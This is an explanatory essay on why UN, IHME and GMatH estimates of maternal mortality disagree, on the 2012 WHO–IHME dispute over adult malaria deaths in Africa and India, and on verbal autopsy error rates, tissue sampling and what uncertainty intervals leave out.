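| Country | UN ratio for 2023 (80% interval) | IHME ratio for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 993 (718 to 1,540) | 586 or lower |
| Liberia | 628 (436 to 913) | 1,210 |
| Central African Republic | 692 (333 to 1,299) | 865 |
| Haiti | 328 (218 to 569) | 819 |
| Eritrea | 291 (176 to 483) | 768 |
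| Sierra Leone | 354 (249 to 537) | 762 |
| Chad | 748 (493 to 1,248) | 728 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 427 (283 to 775) | 713 |
| Cameroon | 258 (196 to 359) | 661 |
| Guinea | 494 (337 to 764) | 626 |
| Gabon | 233 (134 to 424) | 586 |

Among the ten countries on IHME's list, only Chad has similar values from both producers. In six, IHME's figure is outside the UN's 80% interval. The table exaggerates how often the two disagree, because a list of IHME's highest ratios will tend to contain the countries where IHME is high compared with everyone else. It doesn't exaggerate the size of these particular disagreements. IHME's ratios for Haiti, Eritrea, Cameroon and Gabon are all about two and a half times the UN's.

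The global totals of 260,000 and 240,000 deaths are close partly because differences between the country estimates cancel out. With the UN's number of births, IHME's ratio would give Nigeria at least 31,000 fewer deaths than the UN group estimates and the Democratic Republic of the Congo almost 13,000 more. The two independent teams' estimates confirm each other for the global total, but a health minister in Cameroon still has to choose between ratios of 258 and 661.

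### Three models side by side

In *Assessing differences in country-level estimates of maternal mortality* (2025), Ward, Atun and colleagues compared the UN and IHME estimates for 2020 with those from their Global Maternal Health model (GMatH). Unlike the other two models, GMatH is a microsimulation, meaning it simulates individual women through their reproductive lives.

Each simulated woman has a country, an urban or rural home, and a level of education. Her chance of becoming pregnant each month depends on her age, whether she is breastfeeding and what contraception she uses. A pregnancy may end in a miscarriage, an abortion or a birth. Her risk of dying from complications depends on factors such as anemia and access to care. If she dies, the program also simulates whether anyone records the death correctly.

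Ward and colleagues fitted the GMatH model to data from 1990 to 2015, including data on fertility, contraception, stillbirths, cesarean sections and deaths. They held back the data from 2016 to 2020 as a test, and the model's 95% intervals contained 96% of the observed values for maternal mortality.

GMatH, a simulation, uses easily observed quantities, such as births and cesarean sections, to help estimate the ones that nobody observes well. A regression like the UN's uses far less of this information. But GMatH needs many more assumptions about how pregnancies go wrong, and a simulation can match the observed quantities while still getting the number of deaths wrong.

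Ward and colleagues called a UN or IHME estimate "convergent" if it fell within GMatH's 95% interval. For the maternal mortality ratio, 88.1% of the UN's country estimates and 85.8% of IHME's were convergent. For the number of deaths, the figures were 76.8% and 71.6%. The UN's percentage may be lower for deaths partly because GMatH includes late deaths in its totals and the UN group doesn't.

These percentages overstate how well the estimates agree. The wider GMatH's interval for a country, the more likely another estimate is to fall inside it, so countries can pass the test because their data are poor. The median gap between GMatH's ratio and the other producers' was a little over 30 deaths per 100,000 births, but the largest gaps were 656 with the UN group and 960 with IHME.

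Nigeria was among the countries where all three models disagreed. For 2020, IHME estimated fewer than 30,000 maternal deaths there and the UN group estimated more than 80,000, with GMatH in between. The largest gap by which a UN estimate exceeded GMatH's for any country was 33,519 deaths. That gap must be Nigeria's, because the UN group estimated fewer maternal deaths than that in every other country. GMatH's estimate for Nigeria was therefore probably a little under 50,000.

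The lower figures from GMatH and from the surveys are not independent evidence, because Ward and colleagues fitted GMatH directly to the surveys' ratios of pregnancy-related deaths to births. If Nigerian women forget sisters who died, GMatH is likely to repeat part of that error, while the UN group's method avoids it by taking the number of women's deaths from elsewhere. The middle value is therefore not necessarily the best one.

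Ward and colleagues then listed the ten countries with the largest average gaps in deaths and the ten with the largest gaps in ratios. The lists overlapped, which left 15 countries. For ten of them, the available data on maternal mortality were survey ratios of pregnancy-related deaths:

- In Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Haiti, Mozambique, Nigeria and Yemen, neither the UN's estimates nor IHME's converged with GMatH's, for deaths or for ratios.
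- In Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea and Tanzania, at least one estimate did.

Of the other five countries, only Tajikistan had no convergent estimate. Its data were maternal deaths from a register.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the conversion. The UN group and IHME have to make several assumptions to turn a survey's pregnancy-related ratio into a share of women's deaths, while GMatH can use the ratio as it is. They also found that the three models had similar fertility rates, so differences in births probably don't explain much. Their explanation fits the arithmetic for Nigeria, where the gap comes from the number of women's deaths used in the conversion.

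The ten-out-of-15 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country can only have a very large gap in deaths or ratios if it has many deaths or a high ratio, and such countries tend to be poor and to rely on surveys. The result would be stronger evidence if survey-only countries made up a smaller share of equally poor countries where the models agree. The models may also disagree because other data are lacking, rather than because of the conversion itself. The remedy might be the same in either case, since a register that recorded causes of death would remove the need for the conversion and give all three models data to fit.

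### The dispute of 2010

The UN and IHME, the two main producers of estimates, first disagreed publicly in 2010. The UN's most recent figure at the time was 536,000 maternal deaths for 2005. That April, IHME researchers published an estimate of 342,900 for 2008 in *The Lancet*, and newspapers reported a sharp decline.

Richard Horton, the journal's editor, told the *New York Times* that advocates for women's health had pressed for a delay until after some important meetings on maternal health. They feared good news would make their cause seem less urgent, but Horton published anyway.

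The advocates' concern about timing was reasonable, because governments were about to decide how much to spend on maternal health, and a single estimate from a new model might turn out to be wrong after the money had gone elsewhere. The argument for publishing was that donors should decide using the best available figures, and that a decline could support spending more, because it suggests that the money works. Withholding results for political reasons would also have given people good reason to distrust later estimates.

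In September 2010 the UN group published a new 2008 estimate of 358,000, only 4% higher than IHME's. The two groups' figures were now close for 2008 but differed for 1990. IHME's global ratio fell from 320 in 1990 to 251 in 2008, a decline of 22%, while the UN's fell from 400 to 260, a decline of about 35%. IHME's estimates had worried advocates because they seemed to show too much progress, but they showed less than the UN's did. The apparent drop from 536,000 to 342,900 came from comparing the UN's old figure with IHME's new one.

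People still make this mistake. *Women*, a page on Nigeria from the European Union Agency for Asylum, gives the survey ratio of 512 as the figure for 2024 and calls it a reduction from the UN's 993 in 2023.

Both producers have kept publishing since 2010, and each has a reasonable case. The UN group has governments review its estimates and uses the same totals for births and deaths throughout. But only 62 of 195 countries and territories took part in the consultation for the 2025 report, and only eight of those were in WHO's African Region. IHME is independent of the governments whose performance it estimates and of the UN agencies that run programs in those countries. A second set of estimates also makes the uncertainty visible. A reader who has only the UN's figure for Gabon has no reason to suspect that another team's estimate is more than twice as high.

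In 2010, IHME estimated Nigeria's 2008 maternal mortality ratio at 608 deaths per 100,000 live births and the UN group estimated it at 840, while the 2008 survey had found 545.

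## The dispute over malaria deaths

WHO and IHME disagreed again in February 2012, this time about malaria deaths. IHME researchers estimated that malaria killed 1.24 million people in 2010, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.69 million. WHO's estimate for that year was 655,000.

The two producers both estimated that malaria deaths had fallen since 2004 and that 91% of the deaths were in Africa. They disagreed mainly about the ages of the people who died.

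The table below combines several sources. The Lancet's *New estimates of malaria deaths* (2012), an editorial printed with the study's abstract, gives IHME's figures by age and region. WHO's reply, which Moscetti (2012) circulated, gives its figure for Africans aged five and over. Lam's *Malaria Estimate Sausages by WHO and IHME* (2012) gives WHO's total for Africa. The other cells come from subtraction, so they are approximate.

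| Malaria deaths in 2010 | IHME | WHO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, aged five and over | 435,000 | 55,000 | 380,000 |
| Africa, under five | 698,000 | 541,000 | 157,000 |
| Elsewhere, aged five and over | 89,000 | 36,000 | 53,000 |
| Elsewhere, under five | 15,000 | 23,000 | −8,000 |
| World | 1,238,000 | 655,000 | 583,000 |

Deaths among Africans aged five and over account for about two-thirds of the gap between the IHME and WHO estimates. WHO pointed out that its uncertainty intervals overlapped with IHME's for most ages and settings, but for this group the lower end of IHME's interval was 307,000 deaths, more than five times WHO's central estimate.

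### How each side built its figure

IHME collected every death record it could find that mentioned malaria, for all ages. Its *Global malaria mortality between 1980 and 2010* (2012) reports 1,150 site-years of data from 105 countries, drawn from death registers and verbal autopsies (interviews with the dead person's family). In Africa, almost all the data came from verbal autopsies in particular districts or villages rather than whole countries.

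IHME then made two corrections. It reassigned to malaria some deaths with vague causes, such as "fever of other and unknown origin". It also adjusted for errors in verbal autopsy, using a study that had compared verbal autopsies with known causes of death at six sites. According to Lam, the second correction raised the estimates by 21%.

Finally, IHME fitted hundreds of models that predicted malaria deaths from covariates such as parasite prevalence, drug resistance, rainfall and bed nets. It chose among them by withholding some of the data and checking which model predicted the withheld part best. This is a good test of a model, but in Africa the withheld data were also mostly verbal autopsies, so a model that reproduced their errors would have passed.

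IHME estimated 380,632 malaria deaths in Nigeria, the highest figure in Africa. Lam found that the only Nigerian data behind the estimate were 227 infant deaths from malaria or fever in one village in 1995.

WHO used different methods to estimate malaria deaths in different countries. For countries outside Africa, and for African countries with little transmission, it estimated the number of malaria cases and multiplied by a case fatality rate, the proportion of cases that end in death. For a hypothetical country with 5 million cases and a fatality rate of 0.3%, this method gives 15,000 deaths.

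That method works badly where malaria is so common that most infections never reach a clinic. For the high-transmission countries of Africa, WHO therefore started from child deaths. It used verbal autopsies to estimate the share of deaths under five caused by malaria, then multiplied this share by the total number of deaths under five. For older people, it used earlier studies of how malaria death rates change with age at a given intensity of transmission. Lam complained that it was hard to find out exactly how WHO had done this, and could not tell whether WHO had corrected its verbal autopsies.

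WHO inferred its estimate of 55,000 malaria deaths among older Africans from child deaths and a prior belief about the age pattern, rather than counting them, so the figure can't be evidence that the belief is right. IHME's estimate of 435,000 used data on adults, but it depends on verbal autopsy being able to recognize malaria in adults.

The agreement about the decline since 2004 is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The Lancet*'s editorial predicted few objections to the conclusion that malaria control had worked. But according to IHME, WHO's model for African countries took account only of population growth and vector control, meaning measures against mosquitoes such as bed nets. Such a model has to show death rates falling as nets spread. IHME's model had more predictors and more data, but it also included vector control.

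### What a small error rate does to a rare cause of death

Malaria has no symptom that a relative could reliably recognize. Fever, confusion and breathlessness also occur in pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. Confusing these illnesses with malaria can affect the total number of deaths attributed to it.

Suppose 100,000 adults die in a country, 2,000 of them from malaria, and verbal autopsy correctly identifies 75% of malaria deaths (its sensitivity) but mislabels 5% of other deaths as malaria (its false-positive rate). It would find 1,500 of the malaria deaths, but it would also attribute 4,900 of the other 98,000 deaths to malaria. The reported total would be 6,400, more than three times the true one, and about three-quarters of those deaths would have had another cause.

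If the error rates are known, a statistician can work backwards. The arithmetic is the same as in the UN group's correction for registers that mislabel maternal deaths. Solving it for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (6.4% − 5%) ÷ (75% − 5%) = 2%, which is correct. But the formula needs the error rates as inputs, and small changes in one of them change the result a lot. The table applies the formula to the same 6,400 reported deaths under different assumptions.

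| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected malaria deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | about 4,700 |
| 75% | 4% | about 3,400 |
| 75% | 5% | 2,000 |
| 75% | 6% | about 600 |
| 75% | 7% | less than zero |
| 60% | 5% | about 2,500 |
| 90% | 5% | about 1,600 |

Sensitivity matters fairly little here. The false-positive rate matters enormously, because it applies to the 98% of deaths that malaria didn't cause.

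Verbal autopsy can overestimate or underestimate malaria deaths, depending on the share of all deaths that malaria causes. With a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the errors cancel out when that share is one in six. Verbal autopsy overestimates malaria deaths below that share and underestimates them above it.

This probably explains part of the dispute. IHME argued that verbal autopsies give conservative estimates, so the true number of malaria deaths could be higher. That is plausible for young children in places where malaria causes a quarter or a third of their deaths, but much less plausible for adults, most of whom die of other causes. In the example, an upward correction of 21% would raise the 6,400 deaths to about 7,700, when the correct figure is 2,000.

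IHME based its correction on real validation data, but little of it concerned African adults. The six sites were in Mexico, Tanzania, India and the Philippines, and Lam counts 217 malaria deaths among them. WHO objected that five of the six had little or no malaria, and that other researchers had questioned the microscopy at the sixth, Dar es Salaam. Byass, de Courten and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on the Global Burden of Disease 2010 Estimates*, noted that only 100 of the more than 12,000 deaths in the validation series were adult malaria deaths, mostly from India.

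Error rates from one place may not hold in another, because a false-positive rate depends on which other fevers are killing people and on who reads the interviews. *Seasonal and temporal trends in all-cause and malaria mortality*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, compared the causes of death assigned by physicians with those assigned by InterVA, a widely used computer program. The physicians assigned more deaths to malaria overall, although the program assigned more among adult women. The study attributes the physicians' higher total to a habit of overdiagnosing malaria where it is common, but could not fully determine which method was closer to the truth.

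### The Million Death Study

The dispute over adult malaria deaths began in India, more than a year before IHME's paper. The Million Death Study uses deaths recorded by India's Sample Registration System, which represent the whole country. It therefore doesn't rely on a single village, as the Nigerian data did, and the only remaining problem is recognizing which deaths malaria caused.

Dhingra and colleagues (2010), in *Adult and child malaria mortality in India*, analyzed deaths from 2001 to 2003 in 6,671 randomly selected areas. Field workers without medical training interviewed families about 122,000 deaths, asked specific questions about any fever, and wrote a half-page account of each death. Two physicians from a pool of 130 read each account and independently chose a cause. If they disagreed, they tried to reconcile their answers anonymously, and an adjudicator settled any remaining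 disagreements.

Of the 75,342 coded deaths between the ages of one month and 70 years, the physicians attributed 2,681 (3.6%) to malaria. This scales up to 205,000 deaths a year across India, including 120,000 at ages 15 to 69. WHO's estimate was 15,000 for all ages.

Dhingra and colleagues gave a plausible range of 125,000 to 277,000 malaria deaths, based on the physicians' initial choices. The low end presumably counts deaths that both physicians attributed to malaria, and the high end counts deaths that at least one did. If so, the range measures how much physicians disagreed about the same interview, but doesn't cover mistakes that both made, such as mistaking a blood infection for malaria.

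WHO rejected the figure. Robert Newman, who ran its malaria program, said that 200,000 deaths "appears too high" and that WHO could not accept the findings without further validation, according to press reports collected by the health policy organization KFF. domain-b's *Lancet's malarial estimation methodology suspect says WHO* (2010) reported that WHO's main objection was that verbal autopsy suits only diseases with distinctive symptoms.

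This objection is serious. By the formula, a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of only 3.4% would produce the study's 3.6% even if WHO's figure of 15,000 deaths were exactly right. Few methods that rely on a family's memory could reliably achieve a lower false-positive rate.

But WHO's figure had an equally serious weakness, because it depended on cases that health services knew about, and 86% of the malaria deaths in the study happened outside any health facility. As Dhingra and colleagues point out, patients whose malaria is reliably diagnosed usually get treatment and recover. So the people most likely to die are the least likely to be in the data. In a comment published with the study, Snow and other malaria researchers, who had not taken part in it, called verbal autopsy imperfect but thought that India's malaria burden had been greatly underestimated.

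The best evidence for the study is geographic. If the malaria deaths were mostly mislabeled fevers, they should be spread across India in the same way as other fevers. In fact they followed the transmission rates that India's malaria program had measured independently. Gelband, Bogoch and colleagues (2020), in *Is Malaria an Important Cause of Death among Adults?*, compared ten states with a lot of malaria with the rest of the country, using data up to 2013. Physicians assigned 20.7% of fever-related deaths to malaria in the high-malaria states and 6.7% elsewhere. (One of the paper's authors, Prabhat Jha, was also an author of the 2010 study.)

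In a rough worst case based on these percentages, every malaria death recorded in the low-malaria states was an error, and physicians made the same errors at the same rate in the high-malaria states. Those errors would still leave about 1,800 of the 6,100 malaria deaths in the comparison, or 29%, unexplained. The study's national figure for 2004 to 2013 was about 150,000 deaths a year, and 29% of that is about 44,000, roughly three times WHO's figure of 15,000.

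Even this may overstate malaria deaths, because families and physicians who know that an area is malarious may be quicker to blame malaria there. Gelband and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their data contain a hint of it, since acute respiratory infections, meningitis and unexplained fevers all made up a smaller share of fever deaths in the high-malaria states. Some of that difference is expected, because extra malaria deaths reduce every other cause's percentage. But the three categories' combined share is about five points lower than this effect alone would make it, so about a third of the 14-point excess in malaria could be mislabeled deaths. Removing that third leaves about 28,000 deaths a year. WHO's figure was probably too low, then, but a true number well under 205,000 is also plausible.

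*Surveillance based estimation of burden of malaria in India, 2015–2016* later used a different method, a survey that actively looked for malaria cases instead of waiting for patients to come to clinics. It estimated 29,341 deaths (range 23,354 to 35,327), comparable to WHO's estimate for the same period. However, it estimated only about 4 million cases, a third of WHO's number. The death estimates were similar only because the survey's implied fatality rate, about 0.7%, was roughly three times WHO's.

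The Million Death Study can't be used to check the 2015–16 estimate. *Spatio-temporal modelling of malaria mortality in India from 2004 to 2013*, which uses the study's data, reports that no data from after 2013 are available. Its last national figure is about five times the 2015–16 estimate, and nobody can say how much of the difference is a real decline in deaths.

### Immunity in adults

WHO objected to IHME's African figure on clinical as well as statistical grounds. People who grow up where malaria is constantly present develop partial immunity. They still catch the parasite but rarely become severely ill. WHO therefore found it hard to believe IHME's estimate that 435,000 Africans aged five and over had died of malaria in one year, nearly two-thirds of its figure for young children. In a University of Queensland news release (2012), IHME's director, Christopher Murray, agreed that medical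 schools teach this view of immunity but said that hospital records, death records and surveys showed otherwise.

The immunity argument is much stronger for Africa than for India. Transmission is low in most of India, so many adults have had little chance to become immune. Both producers accepted that most malaria deaths in South-East Asia, the Americas and the Western Pacific were among people over five. So although the size of the Indian result surprised WHO, its age pattern was not so surprising. The result also provides little evidence about adults in Nigeria.

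Gelband and colleagues argue that the African pattern might be real too. The Million Death Study found that malaria death rates are high in young children, low in young adults, and rise again from about age 45. Verbal autopsies from INDEPTH, a network of sites in Africa and Asia that follow whole communities over time, show a similar pattern for Africa. Immunity to influenza and pneumonia weakens with age, and immunity to malaria might do the same, although it involves different parts of the immune system.

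Streatfield, Khan and colleagues (2014), in *Malaria mortality in Africa and Asia*, tested whether adult deaths attributed to malaria were really caused by other diseases. Malaria death rates in adults were higher at INDEPTH sites where the rates in children were higher (R² = 0.65, meaning that one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the other). The researchers reasoned that if other diseases had caused the adult deaths, those deaths would not be expected to be more common where more children die of malaria.

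However, INDEPTH assigned causes with InterVA, software that requires the user to set the local level of malaria before it runs. If the setting is "high", the program is more likely to classify a fever as malaria, whatever the patient's age. At least some of the correlation would therefore appear even if no adult had died of malaria. Gelband and colleagues note that computer-coded verbal autopsies could have such a bias programmed into them, but they don't apply the point to this correlation.

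Two African censuses also found many adult malaria deaths. In Mozambique, interviewers followed up 10,080 deaths from 2006 and 2007, and two physicians reviewed each one. Malaria accounted for 14% of deaths over the age of 15. In Sierra Leone's 2015 census, malaria was the leading cause of death, and its death rate was higher at ages 15 to 49 than at 5 to 14. But in both countries the cause of death again came from what households reported, so these findings don't resolve doubts about that method.

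### The two series since 2012

Later that year IHME published its Global Burden of Disease estimates for 2010, which covered all diseases and also showed many adult malaria deaths. Byass and colleagues warned readers not to treat this as confirmation of the earlier malaria estimates, because the new figures largely repeated them. IHME and the World Health Organization still estimate malaria deaths separately, and Our World in Data's *Malaria deaths* plots their 2021 figures against each other by country.

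By 2018 WHO had added parasite prevalence to its model for most African countries, according to Gelband and colleagues. IHME had used that predictor in 2012 and listed it among the advantages of its own approach. WHO's model still started from deaths in children under five, so the age pattern of deaths was still an assumption.

WHO also revised its figure for 2010. Its 2011 report attributed 655,000 deaths in 2010 to malaria, 86% of them in children under five. Gelband and colleagues, citing the 2018 report, give about 600,000 deaths, about 75% of them in children. These are round numbers, but they imply that WHO's estimate for people aged five and over rose from 91,000 to about 150,000. The revision brought WHO's age distribution somewhat closer to IHME's but moved its total slightly further away.

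WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) gives the most recent totals, 610,000 deaths and 282 million cases in 2024. Both are slightly higher than in 2023. Eleven countries have about two-thirds of the burden.

WHO recalculates its malaria estimates for earlier years as its methods change, as it does for maternal deaths. Much of the difference between that 610,000 and the 435,000 that WHO's 2018 report gave for 2017 probably comes from recalculation, so the two figures don't show that deaths rose by 40%.

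WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that control measures helped prevent 1 million deaths in 2024. Prevented deaths can't be counted, so the estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the measures, as well as the model used to estimate the deaths that did occur.

### What tissue samples can settle

A complete autopsy would show whether malaria killed someone, but few families agree to one and few poor countries have the pathologists. Minimally invasive tissue sampling is a compromise in which a technician uses needles, within about a day of death, to take blood, spinal fluid and small pieces of organs such as the brain and lungs, and a laboratory tests them for infections. A blood test alone wouldn't be enough, because a partly immune person can carry the parasite for months and then die of something else. In cerebral malaria,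 infected blood cells clog the small vessels of the brain, which pathologists can see in the tissue.

Rakislova, Jordao and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of verbal autopsy, clinical data and minimally invasive autopsy*, tested the method on 264 people who had died in the main hospital in Maputo, Mozambique. Each body had tissue sampling and then a complete autopsy by a different pathologist. The complete autopsies attributed six deaths to malaria, and tissue sampling identified those six and no others.

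Verbal autopsy did badly. InterVA attributed 12 deaths to malaria, twice the true total, but identified only two of the six actual malaria deaths, a sensitivity of 33%. Its false-positive rate was 3.9%.

The results for adults bear directly on the 2012 dispute. Of the six people who died of malaria, two were young children and four were women who were pregnant or had just given birth. Pregnant women were already known to be at high risk. The autopsies found no malaria deaths among the other 112 adults, but InterVA attributed five of their deaths to malaria. Those five had died of meningitis, a fungal infection, gastroenteritis and, in two cases, bacterial blood infections.

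This supports WHO's suspicion, but with reservations. Maputo has little malaria, so its adults aren't representative of rural Nigeria. Finding no malaria in 112 deaths is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. The patients had also reached a large hospital, while the disputed deaths mostly happen at home. Rakislova and colleagues gave InterVA information from medical records rather than from interviews with families, so they tested the software more than the whole procedure.

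There is much more evidence for young children, and it points the other way. The CHAMPS network has collected tissue samples from children who died at sites in seven countries, six of them in Africa. *Validation of malaria-attributed deaths using verbal autopsy studies* (Carshon-Marsh, Bondy and colleagues, 2024) reviews the network's results. In one analysis of 858 deaths of children aged one month to five years, malaria contributed to 30.5%, ranging from 6.7% in Mali to 42.9% in Sierra Leone.

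Two computer programs for verbal autopsy missed most of these deaths. InterVA had a sensitivity of 18.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.9%, while InSilico had a sensitivity of 29% and a false-positive rate of 13.4%. At these error rates, and with a true share of 30.5%, InterVA would attribute about 9% of deaths to malaria and InSilico about 18%. So verbal autopsy undercounted malaria deaths among these children, as the earlier arithmetic predicts for a common cause. When researchers used tissue samples to correct verbal autopsies of children, the estimated share of deaths from malaria rose.

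Carshon-Marsh and colleagues, including Jha, conclude that verbal autopsy's high specificity (its low false-positive rate) makes population estimates of malaria's share "broadly plausible". This seems too optimistic. For children, the low sensitivity can cut the share by half or more. For adults, a false-positive rate of 5% tripled the total in the invented example.

Tissue sampling also raises the question of what counts as a malaria death. In one CHAMPS analysis, malaria was the underlying cause of 16% of deaths between the ages of one and five, and part of the chain of causes in 27%. Many of these children also had severe anemia or a bacterial infection. Even with perfect data, two producers could publish different totals if one counted only deaths with malaria as the underlying cause and the other counted every death to which malaria contributed.

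More recent sampling has also focused on the young. Voskuijl, Chasweka and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of minimally invasive tissue sampling*, studied children who died in hospital in Malawi, and Mandomando, Cossa and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Minimally Invasive Tissue Sampling to Ascertain Cause of Death in Children*, studied children and stillbirths in central Mozambique. Neither study provides much evidence about the 380,000 deaths among Africans aged five and over that made up most of the gap in 2012.

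The false-positive rate for adults is not known precisely. If it is around 5%, pathologists would have to examine about 1,800 adults who died of causes other than malaria to measure it to within one percentage point. Ideally, the sample would come from places with a lot of malaria and include people who died at home. The Maputo study had 112 such adults and found five false positives, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%.

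## What an uncertainty interval includes and leaves out

The range of 1.5% to 10% for false positives in Maputo accounts only for chance in which 112 adults were in the study. It would be just as wide if patients at that hospital were nothing like the rural adults whose deaths WHO and IHME disagreed about. Every uncertainty interval gives the likely size of only the errors that the statisticians included in the calculation, so a reader needs to know which errors those were.

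### Five sources of error

A modeled estimate has at least five sources of error. The last one in the table, structural uncertainty, is doubt about whether the model itself is right.

| Source of error | Example from the UN maternal estimates | Does the published interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A survey finds 40 maternal deaths, but a different sample of households would have given 55 | Yes |
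| Data quality | A register lists a maternal death as a stroke | Partly |
| Fitted parameters | The true effect of income is a little larger than the fitted one | Yes in 2015, probably only partly now |
| Inputs taken as given | The UN Population Division's total for women's deaths is too high | No |
| Structure | Income affects maternal deaths differently in Chad and Chile, but the equation has one coefficient for both | No |

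Where it has a survey's raw data, the UN group estimates sampling error by recalculating the result many times, leaving out a different part of the sample each time, and measuring how much the result varies.

Alkema and colleagues give some corrections to the data a range and others only a single number. The model removes 10% of pregnancy-related deaths in sub-Saharan Africa as not maternal, and that share can vary from roughly zero to 20%. The correction factor for a register can vary from about 60% to 160% of its central value. But the 10% that the model adds to surveys for missed deaths is fixed. If interviews miss three deaths in ten, the survey-based estimates are about 23% too low. The intervals don't allow for an error that all surveys share, and adding countries together doesn't cancel it, because it goes in the same direction everywhere.

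The group has changed how it handles fitted parameters. In the 2025 round, according to WHO, it fits the model to all countries together, then fixes the worldwide parameters and fits each country separately. The country intervals therefore probably leave out uncertainty in the worldwide values. This may not matter much, because the group estimates those values from more than 5,000 country-years of data.

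Uncertainty in the inputs is a bigger omission. Alkema and colleagues left out uncertainty in births and in women's deaths because, in general, nobody had assessed it. They hoped future research would allow a more complete interval. Ten years later, WHO's methods chapter still uses one figure for births and one for women's deaths in each country and year, and describes no allowance for error in either.

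If the UN's total for women's deaths in Nigeria had a standard error of 30%, independent of the other errors, the 80% interval for the country's maternal mortality ratio would widen from 718–1,540 to about 600–1,780. An error of that size doesn't seem excessive, since the UN's figures imply 2.4 times as many deaths per birth as the survey's. The widening would be greater in a country with a narrower published interval.

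The group sometimes widens an interval by hand. For years with wars, epidemics or natural disasters, it multiplies its simulated numbers of maternal deaths by values between 0.9 and 1.2, because there is little evidence on how crises affect maternal mortality. If those values are evenly spread, they add a standard error of about 8%. An interval as wide as Somalia's, 244 to 1,089, would become only about 1% wider.

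An uncertainty interval should be wider where data are scarce. Byass and colleagues found that IHME's intervals for 2010 diabetes death rates were not appreciably wider for sub-Saharan Africa, which had very little data, than for regions with far better data. They concluded that the intervals reflected the workings of the model more than the amount or quality of the data.

### Three totals for 2020

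Structural uncertainty is hard to calculate from inside a model, but comparing models gives some idea of its size. Ward and colleagues list estimates of global maternal deaths in 2020 from the UN group, the 2021 edition of IHME's Global Burden of Disease (GBD 2021) and their own simulation, GMatH. The last column below converts the UN's interval to a 95% interval, assuming the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

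| Model | Maternal deaths in 2020 | Published interval | As a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN group | 301,216 | 272,718 to 343,429 (80%) | about 257,000 to 365,000 |
| GBD 2021 | 194,251 | 164,813 to 229,211 (95%) | the same |
| GMatH | 337,585 | 307,944 to 364,094 (95%) | the same |

IHME's interval overlaps neither of the others. Its upper end is more than 43,000 deaths below the lower end of the UN's published interval, and still well below it after the conversion to 95%. IHME's broader definition should make its total higher, so differences in definition can't explain the gap, and at least one of the two intervals must be wrong.

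The UN group's and GMatH's totals look much closer, but partly by accident, because GMatH's total includes late deaths and the UN's does not. GMatH's global ratio excludes late deaths and is 194 per 100,000 births, against the UN's 224. If GMatH has about as many births as the UN does, its ratio implies about 260,000 deaths on the UN's definition. GMatH's total is therefore higher than the UN's as published but lower on a common definition.

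The three models are also in a different order when compared by ratio. IHME's ratio is 148, with an interval from 126 to 174. GMatH's interval runs from 174 to 210, and the UN's from 202 to 255. GMatH is in the middle and its interval just touches IHME's, while the IHME and UN intervals are still far apart.

Even the UN's own total depends on whether it is reported as a mean or a median. *Global Trends in Maternal Mortality and Efforts to Improve Maternal Outcomes* gives WHO's figure for maternal deaths in 2020 as 287,000, while Ward and colleagues give the UN total as 301,216. They probably used the mean of the UN's simulated totals, whereas WHO publishes the median. A few very high simulated values raise the mean but have little effect on the median.

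An 80% interval and a 95% interval are hard to compare by eye. The UN publishes an 80% interval about 71,000 deaths wide, and IHME publishes a 95% interval about 64,000 deaths wide. For bell-shaped uncertainty, a 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as an 80% interval from the same model. At 95%, the UN's interval is about 108,000 deaths wide, or 1.7 times as wide as IHME's.

Alkema and colleagues say that the UN group uses 80% intervals because maternal mortality estimates are so uncertain. A narrower interval is easier to read, but it misses the true value more often. Even if the model were perfect, the true value would fall outside the interval for about 39 of the 195 countries and territories, or one in five.

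One producer's methods can also give very different answers. HealthDay's *Global maternal mortality ratio reported at 190.5 deaths/100,000 livebirths in 2023* reports that IHME's latest study estimated the extra maternal deaths from COVID-19 with three methods, which gave 1,740, 23,100 and 22,900. The last two estimates are within 1% of each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right if the methods share assumptions.

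IHME's main method is an ensemble, a weighted combination of many models, so its interval includes some of the uncertainty about which covariates to use. But all the models in an ensemble can share the same death totals and the same corrections to the data, and the interval doesn't account for errors in those. In 2020, IHME's interval didn't overlap with either of the other two producers' intervals.

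### Tests on withheld data

Statisticians usually test a model's intervals by counting how many withheld observations fall inside them. Well-calibrated 80% intervals will contain about 80% of those observations.

Alkema and colleagues tested the UN model twice, first by withholding a random fifth of the observations and then by withholding everything from 2007 onward. For the second test, they checked the latest withheld observation in each country.

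| Data withheld | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 85% of 187 observations inside the interval | 89% of 248 |
| Everything from 2007 onward | 84% of 43 | 81% of 80 |

These are good results for 80% intervals, but the central estimates did less well. When the model was fitted without data from 2007 onward, the median new observation in developing countries was 15.2% higher than predicted. For a predicted ratio of 400, the new observation would typically be about 460. The model had overestimated how fast maternal mortality was falling. Ignoring direction, the median error was 31%.

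GMatH also passed its own test, with 96% of the withheld values falling inside its 95% intervals, but its estimate of deaths in Nigeria in 2020 differs from the UN's by more than 33,000. Passing such a test is therefore not enough to show that a model is right about a particular country.

Part of the reason is that the withheld observations are noisy. A fair test has to use an interval wide enough to cover errors in both the observation and the model. Suppose a survey has a standard error of 27%, and the model's estimate has a reported standard error of 10% but an actual one of 20%. The test's 80% intervals would still contain about 73% of the surveys. With only 80 observations, a statistician couldn't reliably tell 73% from 80%. But the published 80% interval for the true ratio would contain it only about 48% of the time.

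The other reason is that the tests work by withholding data, so they can't include countries that have none. The second test covered 123 of the 183 countries in the UN group's database, and the 20 countries with no observations couldn't contribute to either test. The results show how well the model fills gaps in countries with at least some data, usually by using other data from the same country.

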